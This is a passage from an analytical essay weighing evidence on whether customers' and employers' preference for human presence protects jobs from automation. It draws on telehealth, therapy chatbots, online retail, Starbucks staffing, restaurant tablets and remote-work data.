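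Patients' tastes can't have changed overnight, so the drop shows how quickly payment rules can change what patients use. *Health systems pause Medicare telehealth visits during government shutdown* (Becker's Hospital Review) cites a trade group's estimate that about 30% of hospitals and health systems stopped offering remote visits to Medicare patients. Some patients received letters warning that they might have to pay the whole bill, or that the clinic was cancelling their appointment or moving it to the office (U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, *With telehealth coverage on the brink, study shows it hasn’t driven up*, 2026).

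The overall fall also understates the effect on care other than mental health. About half of Medicare's remote visits were for mental health, and if all of those continued, roughly half of the others must have stopped. Many of the rest may have continued only because clinics expected Congress to pay them later, which it agreed to do in November. *Telehealth claims continue to fall, as eligibility wavers* (Kyles, 2026) suggests that the lapse may also explain why CMS's figure for 2025 dipped to 23%. Coverage now runs to the end of 2027.

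Smaller differences in payment have smaller effects. Some states require insurers to pay as much for a remote visit as for one in person. *Does Paying the Same Sustain Telehealth?*, a review of research on these laws, includes a study that linked them to a 2.5-percentage-point higher share of remote visits in early 2023. That difference is large for primary care but far too small to explain the 40-point gap between mental health and all other care.

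Payment rules can stop people from using remote care, but they don't explain why patients with both options mostly chose the clinic for a sore knee and video for therapy. The need for an examination and the number of trips explain much more of that choice. This is a problem for the objection to total automation, because patients returned to the clinic for ordinary medicine largely for reasons that a robot able to examine them could satisfy. Even in therapy, where the human relationship matters most, being in the same room turned out to be worth less than the time and rent it requires.

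### Keeping the therapist

Patients who switched to video therapy still had a human therapist, and that relationship may have mattered more to them than meeting in person. *Willingness of Patients With Mental Disorders to Engage in Online Psychotherapy* reports the preferences of 361 patients. The largest share, 39.3%, preferred individual online therapy with a therapist, which was more popular than individual therapy face to face. Only 18.8% preferred a format that relied on technology, a category that included AI, virtual reality and self-guided programmes. These patients were more willing to give up meeting in person than to give up the therapist. But the survey measured only stated preferences, and 18.8% is not a negligible share for products that most patients had probably never tried.

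Many people already take such problems to a chatbot. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health care. In a national survey from early 2025, published in *JAMA Network Open*, about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21, and about 22% of those aged 18 to 21, said they had used generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Most of these users said the advice helped.

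Not all of this use replaces work by therapists and doctors. A teenager who types out her worries at midnight might otherwise have told a friend, searched the web or kept them to herself. A chatbot also costs little or nothing, while an hour with a therapist often costs more than $100, so its popularity is weak evidence of which one people would choose at the same price. Some people may also find it easier to confess something embarrassing to a machine. Still, the numbers show that more than a few people will discuss their feelings with software.

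### Resistance to medical AI

The best-known research on patients' reluctance to use medical AI predates today's chatbots. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when told a doctor would make the diagnosis, compared with about 26% when told a computer would, although the researchers described the two as equally accurate. Further experiments suggested that people were reluctant because they thought a machine would overlook what was unusual about them, a concern the researchers call uniqueness neglect. Their reluctance shrank when they were told the machine would tailor its advice to them, or when it only advised a doctor who made the decision.

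How long the reluctance lasts will depend on the reason for it. Patients who want human contact for its own sake will go on wanting it however good the software gets, but those who expect a machine to ignore their history may change their minds once it remembers that history better than their doctors do. Longoni and colleagues found good evidence of the second, less durable motive. A quarter of the students in the experiment accepted the computer in 2019, when it offered no advantage in price or accuracy.

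In later experiments, people still judged advice partly by who they thought had written it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed more than 2,000 people identical medical advice and varied only its supposed author. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI had been involved, even alongside a doctor, and were less willing to follow it. But Hatch and colleagues (2025) gave 830 people written responses to couples' problems, some from therapists and some from ChatGPT, without identifying the source. Participants could barely tell them apart, and on average they rated ChatGPT's responses more highly.

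Together these results suggest that many people dislike the idea of a machine's advice more than the advice itself. That is still a real preference, and patients will normally know whether they are dealing with a machine. But participants in an experiment lose nothing by giving a paragraph a lower rating, whereas a patient who insists on a human therapist may have to pay more and wait weeks for an appointment.

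### Software that treats patients

Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who accept a machine as a therapist benefit from it. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot, a therapy chatbot, or a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had improved more in the Therabot group. Participants in that group used the chatbot for about six hours on average, unlike the schoolchildren who left their AI reading tutor unopened. They rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

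The trial is weaker evidence on whether Therabot could replace a therapist. It compared Therabot with no treatment, and staff watched the conversations for signs of danger. Everyone taking part had also volunteered to try a chatbot, so the trial can't show how many patients would refuse one. But it does undermine the claim that only another human can provide the bond patients form with a therapist. People who seek help for anxiety may rarely want what Susskind's dying patient wants, which is for another being to feel their suffering. Most presumably want above all to feel less anxious.

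In physical medicine, companies have mostly used AI as a step before the doctor. At Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, patients using an online urgent care service first answer questions from an AI, which suggests a diagnosis and treatment to the doctor who then sees them by video. Experts who reviewed 461 of these visits for Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77% of cases and the doctors' final decisions in 67%. Patients who use the service accept being questioned by a machine but still see a doctor, which is the arrangement Longoni and colleagues found people minded least.

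In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines. After an initial period of checks, a doctor no longer approves each renewal. Illinois, by contrast, banned the use of AI to provide therapy in August 2025. The ban happens to protect human work in a field where patients have shown they will do without being in the same room. Utah's pilot exposes doctors to automation in a task for which patients seldom wanted a conversation. Someone renewing the same blood pressure tablets for the sixth year mainly wants the tablets, and if the software is quicker and cheaper than a doctor's appointment, a preference for human contact is unlikely to preserve that part of the doctor's job.

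## Shops, cafés and restaurants

Americans now do a larger share of their shopping online than they did in the lockdowns of 2020. The share fell for about two years as shops reopened, then started rising again. Online shopping is a closer parallel to automation than remote teaching or video appointments, because customers usually search, choose and pay through software, without a shop assistant or cashier. People still pack and deliver the goods.

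### Online sales since 2019

*E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (FRED, 2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the online share of US retail sales. The Census Bureau supplies the figures and adjusts them for seasonal patterns such as Christmas shopping.

| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 10.8 | 11.2 |
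| 2020 | 11.9 | 16.3 | 14.9 | 15.0 |
| 2021 | 14.9 | 14.6 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| 2022 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| 2023 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| 2024 | 15.9 | 16.1 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 2025 | 16.0 | 16.3 | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| 2026 | 17.0 | 17.1 | | |

The share rose from the end of 2019 to a peak, then lost about two fifths of that gain by spring 2022. It returned to its peak level in spring 2025 and rose above it that summer.

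Online sales made up 17.9% of US retail sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Census Bureau release of 19 November, which Nordqvist (2026) summarises in *Nearly 18% of US retail sales were online in the third quarter*. The table omits this figure because the Bureau revised its past estimates at the same time. Online sales grew by 1.6% from the second quarter and all retail sales by 1.1%, so the second-quarter share on the new basis must have been about 17.9 × 1.011/1.016, or 17.8%. Nearly all of the apparent rise from 17.1% to 17.9% therefore comes from the revision. The revision may also have changed the figure for the 2020 peak, so it is safer to compare figures within the old series, where 17.1% is clearly above the peak of 16.3%.

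Online sales are still growing fairly fast. They were 10.4% higher than a year earlier, compared with 5.6% for all retail sales, and PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) attributes almost a third of the increase in retail spending to online shops.

The pandemic seems to have brought forward a shift to online shopping that was already under way, so the fall in the online share in 2021 and 2022 was not proof of a lasting preference for shops. Between the end of 2014 and the end of 2019 the online share rose from 6.6% to 11.2%, or 0.92 percentage points a year. Another six and a half years at that rate would have taken it to 17.2% by the second quarter of 2026, almost exactly the actual figure. The match is partly luck, since the slower average pace of the ten years to 2019 would have given 15.8%. On either calculation, though, the share in 2022 was coming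 back down towards its earlier path, and it never fell below it.

High petrol prices probably deepened the dip. Total retail sales include fuel, which people seldom buy online, and American petrol prices hit a record in June 2022. When drivers spend more on petrol, the online share of sales falls even if nobody changes how they shop.

The online share of retail sales stayed between 14.2% and 15.0% for two and a half years before it started to climb, so a few flat years in online courses and video appointments are weak evidence that people have finished changing their habits. These plateaus may well be more permanent than the one in retail, because they have lasted slightly longer and video appointments had no strong upward trend before 2020 to return to.

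More than four fifths of retail spending still takes place offline, but this is weak evidence that shoppers want to deal with staff. People go to shops to try on shoes, choose their own tomatoes and take things home the same day, and in a large supermarket they may speak to nobody until they reach the till. Some online sales also involve staff, because the official definition counts a sale as online whenever the customer orders or agrees the price over the internet, according to FRED. That includes groceries ordered by app and loaded into the customer's car by an employee.

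### Amazon's shops without tills

In January 2026 Amazon said it would close all its Go convenience stores and Fresh supermarkets. Wahba (2026), in *Amazon is closing its futuristic Go and Fresh stores*, counts 14 Go and 58 Fresh stores, though other counts differ by one or two. Go opened in 2018 with a system called Just Walk Out. Cameras and sensors recorded what customers took, and Amazon charged them after they left, so they never queued or dealt with a cashier. At first glance, the closures suggest that shoppers rejected a shop without people.

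Most of the closed shops had already stopped using the system, however. Amazon removed Just Walk Out from its American Fresh stores in 2024, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Amazon retreats in grocery with Fresh and Go closures*, so it can't have been what put customers off those stores in 2026. Amazon's stated reason for removing it also had little to do with missing cashiers. Amazon said customers had liked skipping the queue but also wanted to find products and deals easily, see their receipt as they shopped and know how much they had saved. It replaced the system with a "smart" trolley that could show them these things.

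Amazon has a poor record even with shops that have staff to serve customers. Wahba lists chains selling books, toys and electronics, and clothing, as well as kiosks in shopping malls, all of which Amazon has closed. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst whom Wahba quotes, blames poor merchandise and presentation for the failure of Go and Fresh. Amazon says it hadn't found "the right economic model needed for large-scale expansion", which could cover anything from high costs to weak sales.

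The shops have closed, but Amazon now sells their technology, Just Walk Out, as a service, and other businesses use it at more than 360 of their own sites. If customers strongly disliked buying from a shop without a cashier, these businesses would have good reason to avoid the technology.

That evidence is also limited. The system suits places such as sports stadiums, where people are in a hurry and have few other places to buy a drink, so its use there is better evidence that customers tolerate it than that they prefer it. And 360 sites is a tiny number for a country with well over 100,000 convenience stores. Eight years after the first Go store opened, ordinary supermarkets have mostly kept their tills. Either the cost of fitting a whole supermarket with cameras and sensors or customers' indifference to the system would be enough to explain that.

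Amazon is also still opening staffed shops. It plans more than 100 new branches of Whole Foods, the supermarket chain it bought in 2017, and a superstore near Chicago that should employ about 500 people. Its retreat from Go is therefore consistent with a mild preference among customers for staffed shops, but it isn't good evidence of one, because the Go shops differed from the staffed ones in nearly every other way too.

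### Self-checkout

Other retailers have cut back on self-checkout, but theft explains their decisions better than customers' feelings do. In 2024 Dollar General, an American discount chain, removed self-checkout from about 12,000 shops. It started with the shops that were losing the most goods to theft and error, which it would have had no reason to do if it were responding mainly to customers' complaints.

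A small increase in unpaid goods can cancel most of what a shop saves with self-checkout. Suppose the machines save $20 an hour in wages and customers put $1,000 of goods through them each hour. If an extra 2% of those goods leave without being paid for, the shop loses goods priced at $20, and most of the saving is gone. The shop might bring back its cashiers even if every customer preferred the machine. Timothy Lee's explanation for the convenience-store clerk follows the same logic.

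Target, another large American chain, limited self-checkout to ten items in most of its shops in 2024 but kept the machines. That makes sense if customers are happy to scan a few items themselves but hate scanning a full trolley. Booths, an upmarket grocer in the north of England, is the clearest case of a retailer citing customers' dislike of self-checkout. It removed the machines from all but two of its shops in 2023, saying that customers found them slow, unreliable and impersonal. Only the last complaint is about the absence of a person, and one would expect to hear it at a small chain that sells itself on service.

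Self-checkout is a poor model of a machine replacing a worker, because it moves the scanning and bagging from a paid cashier to an unpaid customer. People can resent doing this work without caring about human company. A shopper who hates self-checkout might like Just Walk Out, which removes the scanning as well as the cashier.

### Starbucks

Imas uses Starbucks as the opening example in his case for the relational sector, the part of the economy in which the human provider is part of what customers buy. Coffee is a standardised product that machines can easily make, so if customers wanted only the drink, Starbucks should have been among the first chains to replace its staff. According to Imas, the company automated more of the work, decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each shop.

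Starbucks automated only part of its baristas' work. It redesigned its counters and introduced equipment that reduced the steps in making cold drinks, while cutting staff hours. Brian Niccol, who became chief executive in 2024, told investors in spring 2025 that the company had hoped the equipment would make up for the lost labour, but that it hadn't. He slowed the introduction of the equipment, put more staff in the shops, and brought back ceramic cups, comfortable seats and handwritten notes on takeaway cups. Starbucks also decided to phase out its pickup-only shops, which had nowhere to sit.

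Sales then recovered. The table gives figures for the whole company, taken from its results and news reports. "Comparable sales" means sales at shops open for at least 13 months, so new branches don't inflate the growth.

| Quarter | Comparable sales, change on a year earlier | Operating margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October–December 2024 | −4% | 11.9% |
| July–September 2025 | +1% | 2.9% |
| October–December 2025 | +4% | 9.0% |
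| July–September 2026 | +7.2% | 10.8% |

Durbin (2026) reports in *Starbucks says US sales remain a bright spot* that comparable sales in the United States rose by 7.7% in the last of these quarters. Across North America, they rose by 6.6% over the financial year. Growth there was 4% in the first quarter and 7.9% in the last, so it must have averaged about 7% in the two quarters between. This sustained recovery followed a decision to employ more people.

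It is less clear whether the extra staff paid for themselves. Starbucks' *Q1 Comparable Store Sales Accelerate to 4% Globally and in the U.S.* suggests that they did not in the short run. In North America at the end of 2025, revenue at company-run shops was $268 million higher than a year earlier, but the cost of running shops, which includes wages, was $327 million higher. Coffee prices and tariffs added further costs, and the region's operating margin fell from 16.7% to 11.9%.

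In the summer of 2026, after two years and a great deal of hiring, Starbucks was earning about as much per share as it had when Niccol arrived. Earnings per share, adjusted for one-off costs such as restructuring, were 80 cents, up from 52 cents a year earlier. The 52 cents was down 34% from the year before, according to MarketBeat (2025), which implies about 79 cents in the summer of 2024. Net income rose to five times its level a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Starbucks Q4 revenue falls 4.5 pct, net income surges 408.8 pct* (2026), but adjusted earnings are a fairer measure because restructuring costs had made the earlier quarter unusually bad.

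Customers were also slow to return. In North America the number of transactions at comparable shops fell by 8% in the last quarter of 2024 and rose by 3% a year later, which would leave it about 5% below its level in late 2023 (0.92 × 1.03 ≈ 0.95). In the summer of 2026 most of the growth across the company came from customers spending more per visit, with the average bill up 5.2% and the number of transactions up 1.8%. Transactions probably grew faster in America, because Durbin reports that traffic in international shops fell, but bigger bills are weaker evidence than extra visits that people were coming for the baristas.

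Too much else changed at the same time to credit the staff with the whole recovery:

- Starbucks closed 627 shops in North America and Europe in September 2025. Some of their customers presumably moved to nearby branches, which raises comparable sales even if nobody drinks more coffee. The 250 North American closures of September 2026 came too late in the quarter to matter much.
- It sold new drinks. Matcha alone has become a $1 billion business, which Starbucks credits with bringing people in during the afternoon.
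- Deliveries grew by about 30% in the year to summer 2025. A customer who has coffee delivered never meets the barista.
- It added software along with the staff. MarketBeat reports that the new service standard came with SmartQ, a program that decides the order in which baristas make drinks, and StockStory (2026) that Starbucks extended an AI assistant for employees across North America.

Starbucks reversed its attempt to run shops with fewer people, but it also gave its staff more software, so Imas's description of automation being rolled back is only partly right.

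Even the effect of the staff themselves has two possible explanations. More baristas mean more conversation and more handwritten notes, but also shorter queues, and MarketBeat lists faster service in cafés among the results. Customers who came back for the warmth would be hard for a machine to win over, but those who came back for the speed would be happy with a machine that was faster still. The sales figures don't separate these groups. Niccol evidently thinks hospitality matters, and he has better information than outsiders do, but he also has an interest in promoting his strategy.

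Starbucks's division for packaged coffee and bottled drinks, which sells its products without baristas, is also doing well. Its revenue grew by 20% in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 5% at the company's own shops, and its operating margin was 41%, several times that of the shops. The division brings in only about a twentieth of total revenue, and higher coffee prices may account for some of its growth. But customers who make Starbucks coffee at home have chosen to go without a barista, and they save money by doing so.

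Starbucks, a large company with every incentive to cut its wage bill, judged in 2025 that it had cut staff too far, and its sales rose after it changed course. This counts against forecasts in which firms shed staff as soon as equipment can do part of the job. But it has little bearing on what customers would choose if a machine could run the whole café well and sell the coffee at half the price.

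### Waiters and tablets

In 2013 Ziosk, an American company, put tablets on the tables at 125 branches of Chili's, a restaurant chain, so that customers could order and pay without a waiter. Thousands of restaurants now have such devices, and others let customers order from their own phones. Adam Ozimek argues in the Economic Innovation Group essay on the human touch that, in theory, this automated the waiter's job more than a decade ago. The United States still has 1.9 million waiters.

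Ozimek's best evidence comes from restaurants that offer both tablets and waiters. At Olive Garden, an Italian restaurant chain, customers can order and pay on a tablet, but a waiter still greets them, offers to take the order and returns during the meal. The restaurant pays for both, which suggests that the waiter adds something. Ozimek also notes that expensive restaurants are the least likely to use tablets, and that the most expensive ones have more people serving each table. So customers who can afford whatever service they like are choosing more service from people.

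But a tablet only takes the order and the payment. Someone still has to bring the food, refill the glasses, clear the table and handle small problems such as a dropped fork. Much of the waiter's job may therefore survive because there is no cheap robot that can do this work in a crowded room, rather than because customers want a human present. The return to the doctor's surgery is ambiguous for the same reason.

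American pay practices also protect waiters from automation. Federal law lets restaurants pay tipped staff as little as $2.13 an hour if tips bring them up to the ordinary minimum wage. Many states require more, but where the low rate applies, customers pay most of a waiter's wage, so a restaurant saves very little in wages by replacing the waiter with a tablet.

Tips give a rough idea of what customers will pay to be served by a person. A couple who spend $60 on dinner and tip 20% pay $12 for service they could largely avoid at a counter-service restaurant. Millions of people make that choice every week. They are also paying for better food, a table for the evening and the sense of a night out, so the $12 is closer to an upper limit on the value of being served by a person than a measure of it.

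Customers readily give up service by a person when the meal is quick and cheap. McDonald's and many other fast-food chains have installed touch-screen kiosks next to their tills. Shake Shack, a burger chain, has told investors that customers spend more per order at a kiosk than at the till, perhaps because the screen always offers extras and customers can accept them without anyone hearing. The food costs the same either way, so customers are choosing fairly directly between a person and a machine, although a restaurant can push them towards the kiosks by leaving only one till open. Kiosks don't necessarily reduce the number of staff if the bigger orders mean more work in the kitchen.

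Takeaway is even stronger evidence against a general wish to be served. The National Restaurant Association, the industry's trade group, estimated in 2025 that nearly three quarters of restaurant traffic was for food eaten elsewhere, including drive-through and delivery. This was already the majority before the pandemic, and the share grew afterwards, even though dining rooms had long since reopened. These customers want someone else to cook but don't need a waiter, and many have at most a few seconds' contact with anyone. The estimate counts orders, not dollars, so a drive-through burger counts as much as a three-hour dinner. People evidently want table service on some occasions and will pay well for it then, but on most occasions they do without it.

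### Jobs in shops and restaurants

Ozimek writes that self-checkout has "failed to replace" shop staff, since the United States still has 3.2 million cashiers and another 4.2 million people in retail sales. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year projections differ considerably by occupation.

| Occupation | Current employment in the US | Projected change over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cashiers | 3.2 million | A fall of about 10% |
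| Retail sales workers | 4.2 million | Little change |
| Waiters | 1.9 million people, in 2.3 million jobs | A fall of 1% |

The two figures for waiters differ because one comes from a survey of individuals and the other from a survey of employers, which counts a person with two waiting jobs twice. Based on the higher figure, the projection amounts to about 23,000 fewer waiters, compared with roughly 320,000 fewer cashiers.

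These projections are cautious extensions of recent trends. They don't account for the possible invention of a good robot waiter, so a small projected fall isn't evidence that waiters would keep their jobs if one were invented. They do show how the occupations differ under existing technology. The phrase "failed to replace" understates the decline in cashiers, whose numbers were already down from about 3.6 million in 2019. Cashiers deal with more customers face to face in a day than almost any other worker, but that contact has done little to protect their jobs.

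## Working from home

Americans still work from home more than three times as much as they did before the pandemic. Davis (2024), in *Work from home, AI, and the labor market*, puts the share of paid days worked at home at 7.2% in 2019 and above 50% in spring 2020. By July 2026 it was about 26%, according to Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*. More than half of the original increase has disappeared, but most of that decline had happened by 2022, and the rest of the increase has lasted.

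In the year to August 2026, 12% of full-time employees worked entirely at home, 26% split the week between home and workplace (hybrid work), and 62% worked entirely on site. Many of the 62% had no choice, because tasks such as stacking shelves and changing dressings can't be done from home.

Online shopping is roughly where its earlier growth would have taken it, but working from home is far above its old trend. The share of days worked at home grew nearly 6% a year between 1975 and 2019, from 0.6% to 7.2%. Seven more years at that rate would have brought it to about 11%. Barrero and colleagues equate the lasting rise with almost 40 years of pre-pandemic growth, but the number of years depends on how the trend is extended. Going from 7.2% to 26% would have taken about 23 years if the share had kept growing by the same percentage each year, and about 125 years if it had kept gaining the same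 number of percentage points. On any of these calculations, the pandemic did much more than bring forward a change that was about to happen.

Much of the apparent preference for working in the same room before 2020 turned out to be habit, stigma and inexperience. Employers and staff chose to work in person for 93% of paid days in 2019, even though most of the technology for remote work was ready, including home broadband, tolerable video calls and shared online files. Slow adoption of AI today could be misleading in the same way if it is taken as evidence that employers want people. Davis draws a different lesson from the same history. Remote work spread slowly for decades until a pandemic forced it on everyone, and Davis expects AI to spread at the usual slow pace because nothing comparable is forcing firms to adopt it.

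### How the survey counts days

The recent figures come from the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, which Barrero and colleagues have run online every month since May 2020. They ask people which days of the previous week they worked at least six hours, and where, so answering emails at home after a day at the office doesn't count as working from home. The sample covers US residents aged 20 to 64 who earned at least $10,000 in the previous year. The researchers drop the 16% or so who rush through the questions, then weight the rest to match the workforce by age, sex, education and earnings.

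An online survey misses people who never use a computer or smartphone, and Barrero and colleagues acknowledge that it may include too many people who are comfortable with technology. People comfortable with technology probably work from home more than average, so the true share could be somewhat lower. The monthly figures also fluctuate. *Work from Home Rate* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026) gives the share as 27.3% in December 2025, 24.5% in January 2026 and 26.9% in March, so a change of a point or two between months means little.

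Annual averages are steadier. They show a slow decline, mostly among graduates:

| Percentage of full paid days worked at home | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High school or less | 31.4 | 20.3 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| One to three years of college | 39.0 | 27.6 | 25.9 | 25.1 | 23.1 |
| Four-year degree | 54.5 | 37.2 | 34.8 | 33.8 | 30.8 |
| Graduate degree | 59.0 | 39.5 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 32.7 |

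Barrero and colleagues describe these patterns as stabilising since about 2023. This fits people with the least education, but remote work among people with four-year degrees has fallen another four percentage points since then. The people most able to work remotely may still be gradually returning to the office. By contrast, the business executives Davis and his colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected remote work to grow modestly over the next five years.

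### Office visits and orders to return

Visits to office buildings have also only partly recovered. Placer.ai estimates foot traffic at about 1,300 high-end American office buildings, excluding government ones. Visits in July 2026 were 23.6% below their July 2019 level, according to *July 2026 Placer.ai Office Index* (Margalit, 2026). *August 2026 Placer.ai Office Index* (Margalit, 2026) reports a gap of 32.5% for August. August 2026 had one working day fewer than August 2019, and adjusting for that reduces the gap to about 29%.

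Office visits in the first half of 2026 were 6% higher than a year earlier but 31.2% below 2019, according to Commercial Observer's *Return-to-Office Gained New Momentum in First Half of 2026* (2026). At 6% growth a year, they would return to their 2019 level in a little over six years. That pace isn't assured, since visits grew only 1.9% in the first half of 2025.

Visits also depend on how many office jobs there are. Margalit links the weak figures for Washington, D.C., to a regional job market that lost more than 100,000 jobs in a year. Miami was almost back to its 2019 level in July, while Denver was 45.3% below it in April, according to CommercialSearch's *2026 Placer.ai Office Index* (2026). Denver's employers are unusually relaxed about remote work, which probably explains more of the gap than any difference in how much people like their colleagues.

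Employers have meanwhile issued stricter orders to return to the office. In January 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to end remote working as soon as practicable (White House, *Return to In-Person Work*, 2025). California brought in a four-day rule for state employees in July 2026. Home Depot now requires its corporate staff to come in five days a week. The law firm Sheppard Mullin will require four days from all its American lawyers and staff in 2027 (ABA Journal, *Sheppard mandates 4-day-per-week return to office*, 2026). British Columbia expects all government employees to work on site five days a week by early 2028 (Depner, *All B.C. government staff due to work on-site five days a week*, 2026).

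Return-to-office orders have had a modest effect on the national figures. When Barrero and colleagues ask workers what their employers plan for the year ahead, the average answer has stayed between 1.3 and 1.5 days a week at home, close to what people have worked since mid-2022. News coverage probably exaggerates the trend because large companies make headlines only when they tighten their rules. Many orders also add only a day or two a week in the office for people who were already coming in.

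### Whose preference it is

Barrero and colleagues find that employees who have worked from home want about half a day more of it per week than they get. They also find that employers offer fewer fully remote jobs and more fully on-site ones than employees want. Office attendance therefore overstates how much employees want to be in the office.

Employers' power to require office attendance depends on the job market. In January 2025, 51% of employees told the CV-writing company MyPerfectResume that they would quit if ordered to return. A year later, only 7% said so. CommercialSearch attributes the change to a weaker labour market, which is more plausible than a sudden change in preferences. Neither figure is a good forecast of how many people would resign. But if employees return because they can't find other jobs, their return isn't evidence that they prefer working in an office.

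But individual wishes can also understate the demand for presence, because one person's choice affects everyone else. Davis gives the example of a team of five who each stay at home on a different weekday. Only a fifth of their days are remote, but the whole team can never meet in person. In March 2024, 40% of work meetings in the United States had at least one remote participant. An employee who would enjoy a full office may reasonably stay away from a half-empty one, where she would commute for an hour to sit on video calls. An order that brings everyone in on Tuesdays gives her the full office she wanted and couldn't get by turning up alone.

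### What workers would give up to stay at home

Davis reports survey answers in which workers value working from home two or three days a week at 8% of their pay on average. Nearly a tenth would want extra pay to do it, more than a quarter don't mind, and the rest would prefer it, though how much pay they would give up varies widely.

*Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (Mas and Pallais, 2017) describes an experiment in which applicants to an American call centre chose between jobs with different conditions and randomly varied wages. On average, they would give up 8% of their wages for the option of working from home. *Home Sweet Home* (Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia, 2025) estimates from the job choices of American technology workers that they would accept a pay cut of about 25% for a partly or fully remote job.

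Survey answers usually exaggerate what people will pay, so it is surprising that the largest estimate comes from real job choices. The most obvious reason is that the studies cover different people. Technology workers earn a lot, can do nearly all their work on a laptop, and may have arranged their lives around working remotely, while the average in Davis's survey includes people with less to gain. The jobs also differ, because a fully remote job lets someone move to a cheaper city and two days a week at home usually doesn't. Cullen and colleagues think earlier methods also understated the preference for remote work. But their own estimate could be too high if remote jobs were attractive for reasons the researchers couldn't observe, such as a more relaxed manager.

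Even 8% of pay is a substantial sum, but people might give it up to avoid commuting, not because they dislike being with colleagues. Someone who earns $60,000 and works 48 weeks a year would give up $4,800 to work from home two and a half days a week, or $40 for each of 120 days. She earns about $31 an hour, and a typical American spends nearly an hour a day commuting, so the time saved, plus petrol, could account for the whole $40. She might like her colleagues and still not think that seeing them is worth the commute, much like the adult students who choose online courses and the patients who see their therapists by video.

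Workers often don't have to take a pay cut to work from home. Cullen and colleagues expected remote technology jobs to pay less than otherwise similar office jobs, but found that they didn't. The lasting shift to working from home therefore shows that many people prefer it when pay is roughly equal. Estimates of how much pay they would give up for it are less certain.

Some people now work for firms far from where they live. Davis and his colleagues studied the payrolls of about 5,800 mostly small and medium-sized firms. In 2019, only 1% of employees lived more than 50 miles from their workplace. In 2023, the share was more than 7% among those hired since March 2020. For these distant employees, returning to the office five days a week would mean moving house or changing jobs.

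### Why employers want people in the office

Employers who insist on attendance spend more on rent and find it harder to recruit and keep staff. They presumably expect something in return, and of the possible benefits, training has the best evidence.

In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company whose main campus had two buildings several blocks apart. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building and others were split between the two. Engineers who shared a building with all their teammates received 22% more comments on their code. When everyone started working from home in 2020, most of that advantage disappeared, which suggests that sitting together had caused it. Even one distant teammate reduced the feedback the others gave each other.

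Because of the feedback, engineers who sat together wrote less code, and the loss was largest among the senior ones, who did much of the teaching. Engineers who sat together also got smaller pay rises at first and larger ones later. By seating them together, the company gave up some output now to have better engineers in a few years. This makes most sense for a firm with many beginners who are likely to stay.

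Working from home two days a week doesn't seem to do much harm. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 1,612 employees of Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. Employees with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home two days a week, while the others came in for all five. Resignations fell by a third in the hybrid group, and the researchers found no damage to performance reviews or promotions over the next two years.

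Working at home all week can be worse for productivity. Atkin, Schoar and Shinde (2023), in *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development*, randomly assigned data-entry workers in India to home or office, and those at home were 18% less productive. About two thirds of the difference appeared on the first day, and the rest developed because the office workers learned faster. Data entry in India differs greatly from American software engineering, and cramped or noisy homes may explain some of the first-day gap. But together the three studies help explain why hybrid work is now more common than fully remote work. A firm can keep much of the training and still offer its staff something they value.

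In all three cases, the employer wants people to be present for what their presence adds to the work. For a concert audience, by contrast, the human performer is part of the product. A software company that wants its engineers to sit together is trying to get better code, and it would have no reason to pay for their presence if an AI system wrote the code as well and as cheaply. It might also need less presence before then, because AI could comment on beginners' code or the company could hire fewer beginners. A drop in hiring of beginners is one possible reading of the mixed evidence on young people's jobs in occupations exposed to AI.

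Some demand for presence among colleagues could last longer. Senior staff may still want to meet to negotiate, settle disagreements or decide whom to trust, even if software does most of the work they are discussing. Some employees also like the office, including most of the tenth or so who would want extra pay to work at home. But employees' enjoyment of each other's company doesn't give an employer a reason to hire them, the way a customer's preference for a human waiter does. An accountant who enjoys the office can keep working there only if someone wants a human to do the accounting.

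### From leaving the office to leaving people

If a firm never sees the person doing a job, replacing that person with software may seem a small step. Remote workers already receive instructions and send back results as data, so a machine that replaced them would not need a body. Timothy Lee argues that jobs that can't be done over Zoom are safe from software, but that leaves the other half of American jobs, which can be done over Zoom, exposed.

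Working remotely removes one obstacle to automation, but a worker at home still supplies judgement, remembers a client's past complaints and takes the blame when something goes wrong. Barrero and colleagues find that hybrid workers use AI the most and people who work entirely on site use it the least. AI use is therefore associated with work that can be done remotely, though the heaviest users still go in for part of the week. Their use of AI doesn't show that they are losing work to it, and hybrid workers also have the highest average earnings.

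*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test by measuring how much freelance work AI agents can complete without human help. Its 240 projects include product design, animation, architecture and data analysis, and most came from freelancers who had done them for paying clients. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human judges then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

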